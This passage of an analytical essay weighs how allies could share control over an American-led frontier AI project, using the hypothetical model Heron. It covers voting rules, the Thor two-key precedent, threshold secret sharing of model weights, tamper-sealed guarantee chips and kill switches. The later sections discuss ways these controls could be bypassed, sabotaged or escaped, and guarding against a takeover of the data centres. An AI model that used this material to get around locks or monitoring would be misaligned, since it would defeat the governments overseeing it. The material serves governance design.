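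Brown's account fits the facts better, because Russia got the flight it wanted on schedule. Three of the other partners had shared NASA's objections, yet Hawes did not use the chair's power to refuse. Russia owned the rocket, the spacecraft and Zvezda, the module where the crew lived. The flight was also delivering a new Soyuz capsule, which the crew would need as a lifeboat, so stopping it would itself have created a safety problem. The partners did get common rules for later visitors, and NASA limited where Tito could go without an escort.

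Physical control still matters when the two countries disagree. On 5 June 2026 NASA ordered five astronauts to shelter in a docked spacecraft because an air leak in the Russian part of the station was getting worse. It lifted the alert an hour and a half later, according to allAfrica's *Cracks in the International Space Station Are Causing Air Leaks* (2026). NASA and the Russian space agency disagreed about how to repair the cracks causing the leak, according to the South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026). NASA could move the astronauts to safety, but Russia controlled the module with the cracks. Despite the dispute, the two countries agreed in July to continue joint operations through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026).

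### Votes or ownership

Intelsat's members jointly owned all the satellites, so no country had one of its own to withhold, and each member's main protection was its votes. The United States needed the support of some of its partners to make important decisions. On the space station, NASA can often act without its partners' agreement, but they may then withhold their equipment.

Under Intelsat's rule for important decisions, Washington could not release Heron until partners with enough votes agreed. If Japan had only a few votes, Washington could get the votes it needed from other partners. Under the station's rules, Washington could release Heron even if every partner objected, but Japan could refuse to run it in a data centre Japan had contributed to the project. That refusal would have less effect than Russia's control of the Soyuz, the station's lifeboat, because Washington could probably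 move the work to Texas, while nobody could quickly replace the Soyuz.

Voting rules let every government calculate its influence before signing, but they can also have effects that are easy to miss, as the growing vote of Intelsat's newcomers shows. The station's rules leave more room for judgment. The memorandum does not specify how long the partners must seek consensus before the chair can decide, and the right not to cooperate is of little use to a partner that doesn't have much to withhold.

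Intelsat's voting rule would be a poor way to decide whether to withdraw Heron. Intelsat could wait 60 days for a decision about a satellite, but a government may need to shut down an AI system within hours. The station's emergency rule would work better because it lets the leader act at once under procedures everyone has already accepted.

### A technology that could overturn the balance of power

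The main doubt about both precedents is that neither project controlled a technology that could let one country dominate the others. A government that lost a vote at Intelsat might have to pay more for telephone calls or accept a satellite it disliked, and a space station partner that lost an argument might have to delay an experiment. But a government that lost a vote on the military use of a much more capable successor to Heron could find its own defences useless.

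The United States also kept the most dangerous technology out of both agreements. Intelsat's members could freely use inventions from its contracts, except those concerning rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads. Armed forces built their own classified satellite systems. The space station is for peaceful purposes, and its partners do not have to share technical data if their national laws forbid it. Civilian and military AI would be harder to separate in this way, since a model like Heron can do both kinds of work.

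Forethought, which proposes Intelsat as a model for an international AI project, accepts that AI will matter more to armed forces than Intelsat did. But it argues that the United States chose to work with partners on satellites because the technology was strategically important. However, Washington mostly wanted prestige and influence abroad from satellites, and these grew when other countries joined, whereas sharing control of a decisive weapon would reduce the advantage of having it.

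In 1964 both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States gave up little by promising to renegotiate. But if AI systems help to build their successors, the leading government might expect its lead to grow and so have less reason to promise its partners more votes later.

Allies have more to bargain with now than they had in 1964. Forethought points out that American AI developers depend on chips from Taiwan and on the Dutch machines used to make them, whereas the United States needed no foreign technology for its satellites. This dependence could win the allies better terms at the start. But their bargaining power would fall if the United States learned to make the chips itself or already had enough. It might then ignore a vote it had lost.

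## Proposals for an American-led AI project with allied members

Researchers have designed several AI projects in which allies would own a share and the United States would still lead. Three of these designs differ mainly in how much say the other members would have. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects Washington to inform and consult its partners, then make the decision itself. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would let foreigners buy voting shares in an American company. The main design in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would use a system of weighted votes, adapted from Intelsat's, for decisions about deployment.

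The projects would eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work people can do, and do it more cheaply.

### Consultation in return for money and chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the American government, allied governments and AI companies. Likely members include Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a large computing cluster in the United States and train a model on it as a pilot. If the pilot worked, they would pay for a bigger cluster every year or two. Private developers could join later. Chipmakers might sell their newest chips to the partnership before selling them to developers that stayed out.

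Belfield considers three ways for the members to decide together. They could require unanimity, give each state one vote, or start from equal votes and add more for larger contributions, roughly as the World Bank does. He thinks all three risk gridlock or the American government being outvoted. He therefore expects the allies to be "notified or consulted", without explicit decision-making rights.

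The allies would still have what the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit". They could negotiate terms before joining, object to decisions afterwards, and leave if Washington ignored them. Belfield compares this arrangement to the Joint Strike Fighter, an American-led combat aircraft programme in which allies have limited access and the United States gets the new capabilities first.

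An ally's threat to leave would be weakest when a deployment decision came up. Suppose Japan had paid for a tenth of a cluster in Virginia and then withdrew in protest the day before the release of the project's model, Heron. The cluster would stay in Virginia, and Heron would already be trained. Washington would miss Japan's money only when it had to fund the next cluster. Paying in stages therefore helps the allies by letting them bargain again every year or two. A country that supplies chips or chipmaking machines can make a stronger threat than one that supplies only cash, since each new cluster needs new chips.

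How the partnership distributed a finished model could matter more than its rules on consultation. Belfield describes two options. The partnership could let users in member countries reach the model over the internet, in which case Washington could cut them off. Alternatively, it could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country, which would be monitored to prevent copying and dangerous modifications. A Japanese licensee would then have a working copy of Heron in Japan, which would be much harder for Washington to withdraw than online access.

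Belfield also argues that a joint project would make better decisions than a secret national one, because the members would have to produce and discuss evidence. He contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, which he says gave allies no part in decision-making. He overlooks Britain's formal right of consent, although Churchill's secrecy in London about the bomb supports his broader point.

### Shares in an American company

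Bostrom, a philosopher, describes a model based on how companies already raise money. One or more AGI companies, probably American, would sell shares to investors worldwide, including governments and citizens of rival powers. Each country's holdings would be capped, perhaps at 20%. Bostrom noted in June 2025 that the industry was already fairly close to this model, since anyone could buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, although insiders held the controlling stakes.

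The shares would carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has ten and a Class C share has a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy Class B or Class C shares. The company could also reserve Class C shares for its founders and other key parties.

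These classes can separate profit from control almost completely. Suppose foreigners own 10,000 Class A shares, Americans own 100 Class C shares, and every share earns the same profit. The foreigners would receive about 99% of the profits but have only 9% of the votes, because the Americans' 100 shares carry 100,000 votes. Washington could also bargain with access to the shares that carry more votes. Bostrom suggests offering Class C shares to countries that help the United States restrict exports of AI chips.

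Even a large block of votes would give a foreign government only indirect influence over deployment. Shareholders normally elect a board of directors, and the board and its managers decide what to sell. Japan could help choose directors who shared its worries about Heron, but it would not vote on Heron's release.

The company would also have to obey the law of its host country. Bostrom accepts that the American government could block a product, halt development until the company met safety standards, and vet technical staff. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. These promises would protect the company's owners, but they would not have prevented the order of June 2026, which restricted Anthropic's customers rather than its shareholders. Bostrom had warned that a host government might limit sales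 of the best AI systems abroad and even at home.

Bostrom describes the result as a kind of "dual veto", in which either the company or the government can stop a product. The company's veto is the useful one for foreign shareholders, because a board they helped elect could decline to release Heron even if Washington wanted it released. But the government has ways around a board that refuses. He points out that the Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to accept and prioritise its orders, and that a federal committee can restrict foreign investors' voting rights.

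Bostrom defends the model as fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Even if every American had an equal stake in the national project, its coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. But control of the company would be much more concentrated than ownership if a few founders held the thousand-vote shares.

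### Putting deployment to a vote

William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) is the only one of these plans that gives allied governments a formal vote on deployment. It proposes nine founding members. Five are the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). MacAskill adds the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because of their part in making chips. He leaves Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join later.

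The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. Members would agree not to train models above a certain size elsewhere without the project's approval, so the United States would have to restrain its own companies too.

Votes would follow equity, meaning each member's ownership share:

- The United States would have 52%.
- The other eight founders would have 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models of their own, would receive 10%.
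- Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only governments would get votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority. These include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, which company develops it, what limits to set on the values the company trains into it, and whether to change the treaty.

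If all 100 points of equity count, a major decision needs 66⅔. The United States can't reach that alone, but it can block any major decision because everyone else together has only 48. The nine founders have 67, a third of a point more than they need. If the eight allies among them split their 15 points equally, each would have 1.875, so a single refusal would reduce the founders' total to about 65.1 and the United States would need votes from outside the group.

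The United States might easily find the votes it needs. If all eight allied founders opposed releasing Heron, they would have 15 points and need more than 33⅓ to block it, so the decision would depend on the countries in good standing and the later buyers. The plan allows China to buy equity. If China bought 15 points, it and the United States would together have 67 and could release Heron over the objections of every other founder.

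### How the United States could reach two thirds alone

A larger gap in the plan is that the draft treaty doesn't specify whether equity sold to non-voting companies still counts towards the total when members calculate two thirds. If it doesn't count, each percentage point a company buys increases the American share of the remaining votes.

Once companies and individuals hold 22 of the 23 points on sale, only 78 points carry votes. Two thirds of 78 is 52, exactly the number the United States holds. Washington could then deploy Heron, or release its weights, without any other government's support.

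The same thing could happen on the project's first day. MacAskill wants the 23 points sold gradually, to pay for successive training runs. Before the first sale, the United States would hold 67.5% of the 77 points already allocated. Its share would fall below two thirds only after other governments had bought more than one point.

The draft treaty is also unclear on whether countries in good standing could vote. It bases voting on equity, which these countries would own, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, and they are not members. If their 10 points carried no votes, companies would need to hold only 12 points for the United States to reach two thirds of the votes alone.

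| Equity that counts towards the total | Points needed for two thirds | American share | Extra points the United States needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 66.7 | 52% | 14.7 |
| 90 points (companies hold 10) | 60 | 57.8% | 8 |
| 78 points (companies hold 22) | 52 | 66.7% | None |
| 77 points (before any of the 23 points are sold) | 51.3 | 67.5% | None |
| 67 points (the founders' equity only) | 44.7 | 77.6% | None |

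Since treaty amendments also need only two thirds, Washington could use the same majority to rewrite the voting rules.

Counting all 100 points, whether or not their owners can vote, would close the gap. Major decisions would become harder to pass as companies bought points. If companies held all 23 points, governments with just over 10⅓ points could block the United States. Another safeguard would be to require, as Intelsat did, a fixed number of votes beyond those of the largest member.

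### Why the founders' clause matters

As another safeguard in MacAskill's summary of the plan, a major decision needs the agreement of at least two thirds of the founding members as well as two thirds of the votes. With nine founders, that means six, so the United States would need five allies to agree, however much equity it had.

Any four allies could stop Heron's release. For example, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block it, and the Five Eyes countries could not overrule them. New Zealand's refusal would matter as much as Germany's because the clause counts governments rather than equity. A deal between the United States and China would no longer be enough to release Heron.

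The United States would still have a veto, because the allies could not reach the required two thirds of the votes without it. The clause itself would not provide that veto, since six of the eight allies could satisfy its requirement without the United States.

The clause is missing from the draft treaty, which requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions. The omission is probably an oversight, since MacAskill includes the clause twice elsewhere and wants "meaningful constraints on US power". But only the treaty would bind governments, and without the clause all eight allied founders could vote against a deployment and lose. A government negotiating such a project should therefore care more about including the clause than about gaining a few extra points of equity.

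Even with the clause in place, Washington could make some decisions about deployment alone, because anything not on the list of major decisions needs only a simple majority. The list covers "when to deploy a model" but not withdrawing one, so Washington could probably shut Heron down without its allies' agreement. That would be useful in an emergency, but it would also let Washington take away a system that allied hospitals used. The list leaves unclear whether using Heron inside the project to design its successor would count as deployment, and MacAskill doesn't name anyone to decide whether a disputed question is major.

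The arrangement would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. As with Intelsat, the allies might hope to get better terms in the second negotiation. But by then the project would have built the technology, and the United States could block any new terms it disliked.

### Why Washington might agree

The proposals give overlapping reasons for the United States to share, the most obvious of which is money. Belfield expects the computing clusters and their power supply to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions. If several governments borrowed to pay for them, each would take a smaller risk. MacAskill estimates that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

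Allied money would buy few concessions if private investors were willing to fund the project. Bostrom observed in 2025 that developers had so far raised enough capital privately, and he says one advantage of his own model is that it needs no large government budget. The tax revenue from the company's profits would also appeal to Washington.

Allied technology is harder to replace. American developers need Dutch machines, Taiwanese chips, and suppliers in Japan and South Korea. Forethought suggests that members could promise the project first claim on new chips and keep them from countries outside the agreement. Allied membership could also help the project recruit foreign researchers, who may not want to build a system that leaves the United States wholly dominant over their countries.

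A shared project might also frighten rivals less. Belfield argues that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack if an American president first had to persuade allies and companies to support one. This reassurance would be stronger under MacAskill's voting rules than under Belfield's, because a president who only had to consult allies could go ahead without their agreement. Bostrom hopes that rivals who owned shares would race a little less hard, since they would profit from an American success, but he doesn't expect them to abandon their own projects.

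Allies could also make threats. Forethought lists several, including refusing to supply chipmaking equipment, selling it to China instead, closing their markets to American AI, and building a rival system together, as European countries did with Airbus to compete with Boeing. Belfield thinks a joint project without the United States could give allies some leverage, but calls it very much a second-best option. Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China, and he doubts that Britain or France could replace it. Britain's need for American aid similarly weakened the leverage it had from uranium in 1947.

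MacAskill replies that the threats might not have to be very credible, because Washington would give up so little. This is persuasive for most of the plan, but less so for the vote on deployment. The founders' clause would let four allies keep the most powerful American system out of use, which is a large concession. Without it, Washington would give up much less, but the allies would have little reason to pay.

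How much the United States would concede may depend on what its leaders expect from AI. In MacAskill's first scenario, they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity, and the main attraction of an international project is sharing costs. In the second, they take seriously an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. He thinks an international project is more likely in the second scenario, because American leaders would make larger sacrifices and allies would make more extreme threats. But leaders who expected an intelligence explosion would also have more to lose by giving foreign governments a veto over it.

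### Objections about speed

A two-thirds vote takes time to assemble, and AI developers release new models every few months. Bostrom worries that treaty organisations would take too long to set up and then move too slowly to compete. Forethought replies that allies need influence over only a few decisions to get most of the benefits, while the United States runs the project day to day.

This reply works better for some major decisions than for others. Members might choose a developer once and revise the limits on a model's values every year, but they would have to vote on deployment whenever the project finished a new system. To reduce the work, they could approve a class of systems in advance, provided each one passed agreed tests, and vote separately only on steps they couldn't reverse, such as releasing weights.

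Preparation could also save time in a crisis. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends detailed plans for emergencies such as the theft of model weights, the discovery of an unacceptable risk, or an attempt by insiders to seize power. It also recommends a risk-monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risks, to estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage of development. If allied governments received those estimates as they came out, they could start deciding how to vote before a system was finished.

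MacAskill's more ambitious answer is to make speed matter less. The project would fund training runs three or even ten times larger than developers would otherwise attempt, and it would have no competitors in the member countries. With a long enough lead, it could pause for months while members argued. The larger runs would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill accepts this in exchange for more control over the final stages. The plan would work badly if China stayed outside and close behind, because every delay would then reduce the project's lead.

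Bostrom's model avoids treaty votes, but it would still give the host government an advantage over foreign shareholders. He concedes that ordinary regulation couldn't keep up if AI improved very quickly, and suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or officials working inside the company. These officials would come from the host government, so the faster AI advanced, the more Washington would know about the company's plans before foreign shareholders did.

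### Objections about secrecy

Adding members also increases the number of people who could leak or steal the technology. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship who spied on the Manhattan Project for the Soviet Union, although several of the other atomic spies were American. To reduce this risk, he would keep the computing clusters in the United States, protected by its security agencies. He points out that Washington already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies.

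Forethought proposes keeping the membership small and requiring strong security from members and contractors. Intelsat's members could see all of its technical information, but an AI project could share only some of its own, and founders might hold encrypted pieces of the model weights instead of complete copies. Joining would also give countries less reason to develop their own frontier AI, which they might otherwise publish for anyone to use.

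Under the open investment model, a company subject to one country's laws can vet its staff more easily than an international laboratory with employees from all over the world. But listing its shares on a stock exchange usually requires it to publish information that competitors could use. Bostrom suggests that regulators could waive some of these disclosure rules, or that a publicly traded holding company could own a large part of the developer, which would stay private.

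All these measures make it harder for partners to know what they are deciding. If American agencies guarded the only cluster and Japan received a short summary of Heron's tests, Japan would be like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, and its vote would add little to Washington's judgment. As a compromise, a small team from each founder could test Heron at the American site but not take the weights away. Allied governments could then base their votes on their own experts' findings, though a few dozen more people would have access.

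### Would anyone sign?

Belfield's partnership would require less of the United States than MacAskill's, but even notice and consultation would be more than the US government gave its allies in June 2026. A government that withheld those would be unlikely to accept a binding vote, so both plans probably depend on a change in political opinion. MacAskill acknowledges this and wants a detailed plan ready in case some event suddenly makes an international project popular.

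American companies would have to cooperate too. Belfield thinks nationalisation very unlikely, because buying the leading developers would cost trillions and seizing them would lead to lawsuits. He prefers a partnership in which the companies can still make a profit. MacAskill would award them contracts, but Bostrom doubts they would find contract work as attractive as running their own projects. Bostrom's design is the easiest of the three to begin, since a company can sell shares without a treaty. It would also require Washington to give up the least control over deployment.

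Bostrom concedes that some governments might still prefer an official project. They might think it a more legitimate way to develop such an important technology, and it could let them avoid American tax on their share of the profits.

MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable. According to a note in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he now thinks it more likely that AI-driven software research will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI behave as intended. Both would weaken the case for such unusual governance. When he shared the plan on a forum in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026), he described it as closer to work in progress than to a finished publication, and said he didn't plan to continue this line of research.

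### A draft in which the United States and China share the lead

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, have proposed giving China equal authority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until people know how to do it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. It mainly restricts training and research, and lets people keep using existing AI models.

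An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would set policy, approve the budget and appoint the head of a technical body that monitors compliance. The council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the agreement, but they would have no vote on the council unless its members admitted them. The council could still invite selected governments to join its debates and see sensitive information.

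The agreement would ban the largest training runs. Medium-sized runs would need American and Chinese inspectors on site and written approval from both. Either country's inspectors could therefore stop a Japanese company's run in Osaka, but the Japanese government could not stop one in Virginia or Shanghai. The ban would begin at a thousandth of the computing power that MacAskill's treaty would let members use without the project's permission.

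The consensus rule would usually favour caution, since either the United States or China could block a looser limit. But either could also undo an emergency measure by withholding its approval. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is ready to sign the agreement, and that the United States would lose its technological lead. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore sets out smaller first steps, including a promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and, later, telling each other in advance about major training runs. The full agreement would give each government a veto over medium-sized training runs in the other's country, so American companies would need the Chinese government's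 permission for theirs.

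## Locks that need more than one government to open

Joint authorisation backs an ally's right of consent with a technical lock, so that an official who controls the computers cannot simply ignore that right. The United States and Britain used such a lock on a nuclear missile from 1958. Researchers have proposed several locks for AI that would split a decryption key among governments, let each government shut down the computers, or build agreed rules into the chips.

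### The two keys of the Thor missile

Thor was an American missile with a range of 1,500 nautical miles, so it could reach the Soviet Union only from a base overseas. Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), the United States supplied the missiles and Britain provided the sites. The Royal Air Force would own and operate the missiles once it had trained crews. The nuclear warheads stayed in "full United States ownership, custody and control", and the two governments had to decide jointly on any launch. Britain eventually had 60 Thors at 20 sites in eastern England.

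Macmillan had asked for the wording about a joint decision. In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, he wrote that the earlier draft would make some people think the missiles would launch automatically if any ally was attacked. The final text still referred to "the circumstances at the time", much like the escape clause in the 1952 understanding on American bases, but with Thor Britain also had a physical safeguard.

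A British officer's key started the missile, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The American officer could not launch the missile alone, and a British crew acting alone could at most have launched a missile that would not produce a nuclear explosion.

The keys also saved time. The Americans could have kept control of the warheads by storing them away from the launch sites, but fitting them all would then have taken up to 58 hours, according to John Boyes in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 42* (2008). Planners expected only 20 hours' warning of a Soviet attack. With the warheads on site and an American holding the second key, crews could launch in about 15 minutes.

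### What the British key was worth

Duncan Sandys, the defence minister, told Parliament that a launch would need a "joint positive decision" by governments, not military commanders. Frank Beswick, an opposition MP, objected that Britain was supplying labour and money for purposes that only the Americans could decide (Hansard, 1958). Historic England describes the arrangement as a veto for each government. Beswick was right that Britain could not use the weapon without American agreement, but it could refuse a launch that Washington wanted.

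At first the British knew too little to operate the missiles alone. Swihart's *Operational Status of THORS* (1959), an American official's record of a Pentagon briefing, describes Royal Air Force officers asking how warhead duties would be divided. The officers wanted to rehearse with dummy warheads and lacked the latest survey of their own launch sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American detachment at each squadron maintained the warheads, ran its own communications and received release orders directly from the American side.

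The second key was needed to launch the missiles but not to prepare them. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the head of Britain's bomber force raised the alert, and his crews made 59 of the 60 missiles ready to launch within 15 minutes, up from the 39 they normally had to keep ready. The American officers, whose own forces were on a higher alert, wore their keys around their necks instead of leaving them in a safe.

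Macmillan secretly offered to immobilise the missiles if that would help Kennedy negotiate with Moscow. Britain could make the offer because its own crews operated the missiles. Kennedy did not need it because he had already agreed the basis of a deal.

The two-key system for Thor missiles did not protect Britain from losing American support. In May 1962 Robert McNamara told the British defence minister that the United States would stop providing logistical support for Thor after October 1964. Britain chose to retire the missiles rather than maintain them alone, and the last ones left service in August 1963. An ally with a key to an AI model could lose its influence in a similar way if the developer stopped updating that model and worked instead on a successor without the lock.

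Britain did not automatically get a second key for later American weapons. In 1983 Lord Kennet asked what a British "finger on the safety catch" would cost for American cruise missiles. The minister replied that Britain had owned and manned the Thor missiles, then estimated the cost of providing 160 cruise missiles (Hansard, 1983). The government evidently thought Britain would have to buy the missiles to get a second key.

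### Coded locks on American weapons in Europe

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that American forces would fire themselves.

Members of Congress had worried that American custody of weapons at allied bases was partly a legal fiction. Officials wanted the locks to stop an ally from seizing a weapon or a mentally disturbed person from firing one, according to the National Security Archive. Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to Europe until plans for the locks were under way.

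The Italian government wanted "control in the use" of nuclear weapons on its territory, but permissive action links, the code locks on American bombs, could not provide it. The locks would have stopped Italian soldiers from using a bomb they had seized, because they did not have the code. But if the president sent the code to an American unit in Italy, the Italian government had no code of its own to withhold.

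The same distinction would apply to a copy of Heron on servers in Osaka. If Washington encrypted the weights and kept the only key, Japan could seize the servers but couldn't run the model. Japan would gain a veto only if decrypting the weights also required a Japanese key.

Armed forces want a weapon that always works when ordered and never works otherwise. A lock makes the weapon less likely to go off without an order, but also somewhat less likely to work when ordered. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. As a concession to the military, the engineers changed the device's name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link", which sounded less restrictive.

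Adding a second government increases the risk that the system will not work when needed. If Washington and Tokyo each had a 95% chance of responding in time, both would respond in only about 90% of emergencies. That might be acceptable if Heron were needed to attack a foreign factory network, since a failure would leave the network running, but it would be harder to accept if Heron were needed to repair a power grid during an attack.

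### How several governments can share one key

Threshold secret sharing divides a secret number into n shares, so that any k holders can rebuild it together and any smaller group learns nothing about it. Forethought suggests one such method, Shamir's Secret Sharing, for its proposed international AI project.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of the United States, Britain and Japan should be able to recover it. The calculation uses a clock with eleven hours, numbered 0 to 10, so counting one hour past 10 gives 0. A computer picks a random step, say 5, and calculates three shares:

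- The United States gets 7 plus one step, which is 12, or 1 on the clock.
- Britain gets 7 plus two steps, which is 17, or 6 on the clock.
- Japan gets 7 plus three steps, which is 22, or 0 on the clock.

If the United States and Britain compare their shares, 1 and 6, they find that the step is five hours. Going back one step from the American share gives 7. Britain and Japan would get the same answer by going back two steps from the British share.

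On its own, Britain knows only that its share is 6. If the secret were 2, a step of 2 would produce that share, and if the secret were 9, a step of 4 would. Every possible secret fits exactly one step, and all the steps were equally likely, so Britain learns nothing about the secret from its share.

These shares are points on a straight line, which any two points determine. To require three holders, the computer would use a parabola, and to require six it would use a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. A real key would be a number with perhaps 77 digits. The project could encrypt the model weights, a very large file, with one such key and share out only the key.

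### Six founders out of nine

In Forethought's plan, nine founding governments would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres after the project has built AGI.

Unlocking Heron takes two thirds of the nine founders, so any six could do it. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave out the United States. Six allies could therefore unlock Heron over American objections, even though the plan's voting rules would let the United States block its deployment. They would also have somewhere to run it, because the plan puts half the project's computing capacity in allied countries.

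Splitting the key in two stages would preserve American authority. If the key is 7 on the eleven-hour clock, the computer could give the United States a random number, say 4, and then split the remaining 3 into shares for the eight allies so that any five of them could recover it. Opening the lock would still take six governments, but one of them would have to be the United States.

| Who must take part | Can the allies open it without the US? | Can the US open it alone? | Who can block it |
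|---|---|---|---|
| Any six of the nine founders | Yes, if six agree | No | Any four founders |
| The US and any five of its eight allies | No | No | The US, or any four allies |
| All nine founders | No | No | Any one founder |
| The US alone | No | Yes | The US |

The choice also affects reliability. If each founder independently had a 90% chance of responding in time, all nine would respond 39% of the time, and at least six would respond 99% of the time. The two-stage split would work about 90% of the time, because it fails whenever Washington does not respond. If Washington permanently lost its half, nobody could open the model again, so Washington would need backups, and each backup would give thieves another target.

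These locks protect only the encrypted copy of the weights. The developer's computers hold the weights in readable form during training, so someone could copy them before the founders encrypted them. Whoever creates the key could also keep it, unless the founders generate it jointly.

With Thor, the British had to turn a key for every missile. Heron's weights, however, must be readable for it to run, so if six governments unlocked it for one approved operation, the people running the data centre could save a copy and use it for other operations without asking the governments again.

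### Chips that enforce agreed rules

Special chips might prevent this copying. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and sealing it against tampering. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or block work that broke an agreed rule. One rule could allow Heron's weights to move only between approved chips, so that operators could run the model without getting a readable copy.

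The chips would accept new rules only if every government in a chosen group had signed them. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and a chip without valid rules would lock. A majority could extend the old rules while the group negotiated, so any one government could veto a change but could not shut down everyone's chips by itself.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a system in which new rules pass with k out of n votes. They expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes alone, which they give as n − k. A state would actually need one more than that. For example, if six out of nine votes are enough, a state with three cannot stop the other six.

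The proposal includes a stronger "mutual veto". In its simplest form, each group of states could disable much of the others' AI computing capacity by withholding an operating licence that the chips need. A narrower veto might cover only new kinds of training run or larger deployments of existing models, but would be harder to build. Aarne and Petrie see the veto as a way for countries that are behind in AI to make the leaders slow down or share technology, and do not expect governments to use it regularly.

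The effect depends on how many licences a chip requires. If Heron's chips needed licences from both Washington and Tokyo, either government could stop them by refusing. If a licence from either were enough, the chips would stop only if both refused. Requiring only one of the two licences would have protected allies from an order like the one in June 2026.

The chips could also let the United States give Japan permanent, private access to Heron without letting Japan copy the weights. The United States could not then withdraw the model, even if it later proved dangerous.

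Shared rules would be hard to reconcile with American primary authority. If every approver had to sign a new rule, Washington could block changes but could not make them alone, even in an unforeseen case. It could regain the ability to act alone by using or making chips without the locks. Aarne and Petrie note that building up a supply of new chips would take time, giving other governments a chance to react.

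### How the chips could fail

A chip can count calculations much more easily than it can identify their purpose. It might block a training run above a certain size, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip controlling a drone could detect whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. A rule against using Heron to attack hospitals would therefore still depend on people checking how American forces used it.

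Sabotage would also be hard to rule out. If inspectors thoroughly tested one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. If only one device were compromised, the chance of catching it would be 0.1%, and one may be enough to steal a model.

Governments might also suspect each other of designing secret ways around the lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. This would make a hidden flaw in one processor much less useful, but an accidental fault in either could stop the chip when it was needed.

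It would be worse if one state secretly learned to bypass the locks and then refused to approve stricter rules or repairs, because its rivals' chips would remain restricted while its own would not. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement whose members only verify each other's behaviour may be more stable than one enforced by chips.

In one model, two rival blocs each place a value of 1 on keeping the agreement. The expected value of cheating first is W × (1 − D) × P, where W is the value of winning the AI race, D is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and P is the first cheater's chance of winning. Suppose W is 1.5 and D is 10%. If the other bloc can respond immediately, P is about 50% and cheating is worth 0.68, so neither bloc gains by it. If locked chips delay the response and raise P to 75%, cheating is worth 1.01, slightly more than keeping the agreement.

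### Kill switches

A kill switch lets a government stop the computers without controlling the weights. Forethought's plan would give the leaders of all nine founding governments access to kill switches in the project's data centres, to guard against an American takeover.

The plan does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop a system that American hospitals and armed forces relied on. If each of the nine governments had a 2% chance of using its switch wrongly in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 17%. Requiring several governments to agree would reduce false alarms but make it harder for an ally to stop a real takeover in time.

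Forethought concedes that the United States might reject these switches and offers a milder version, suggested by the researcher Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. If Japan owned a tenth of them, it could reduce the project's capacity by a tenth, but the other founders could keep running Heron on the remaining chips. Japan would lose its investment in the chips it destroyed, so it would probably threaten to destroy them only over a serious breach.

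### What exists in 2026

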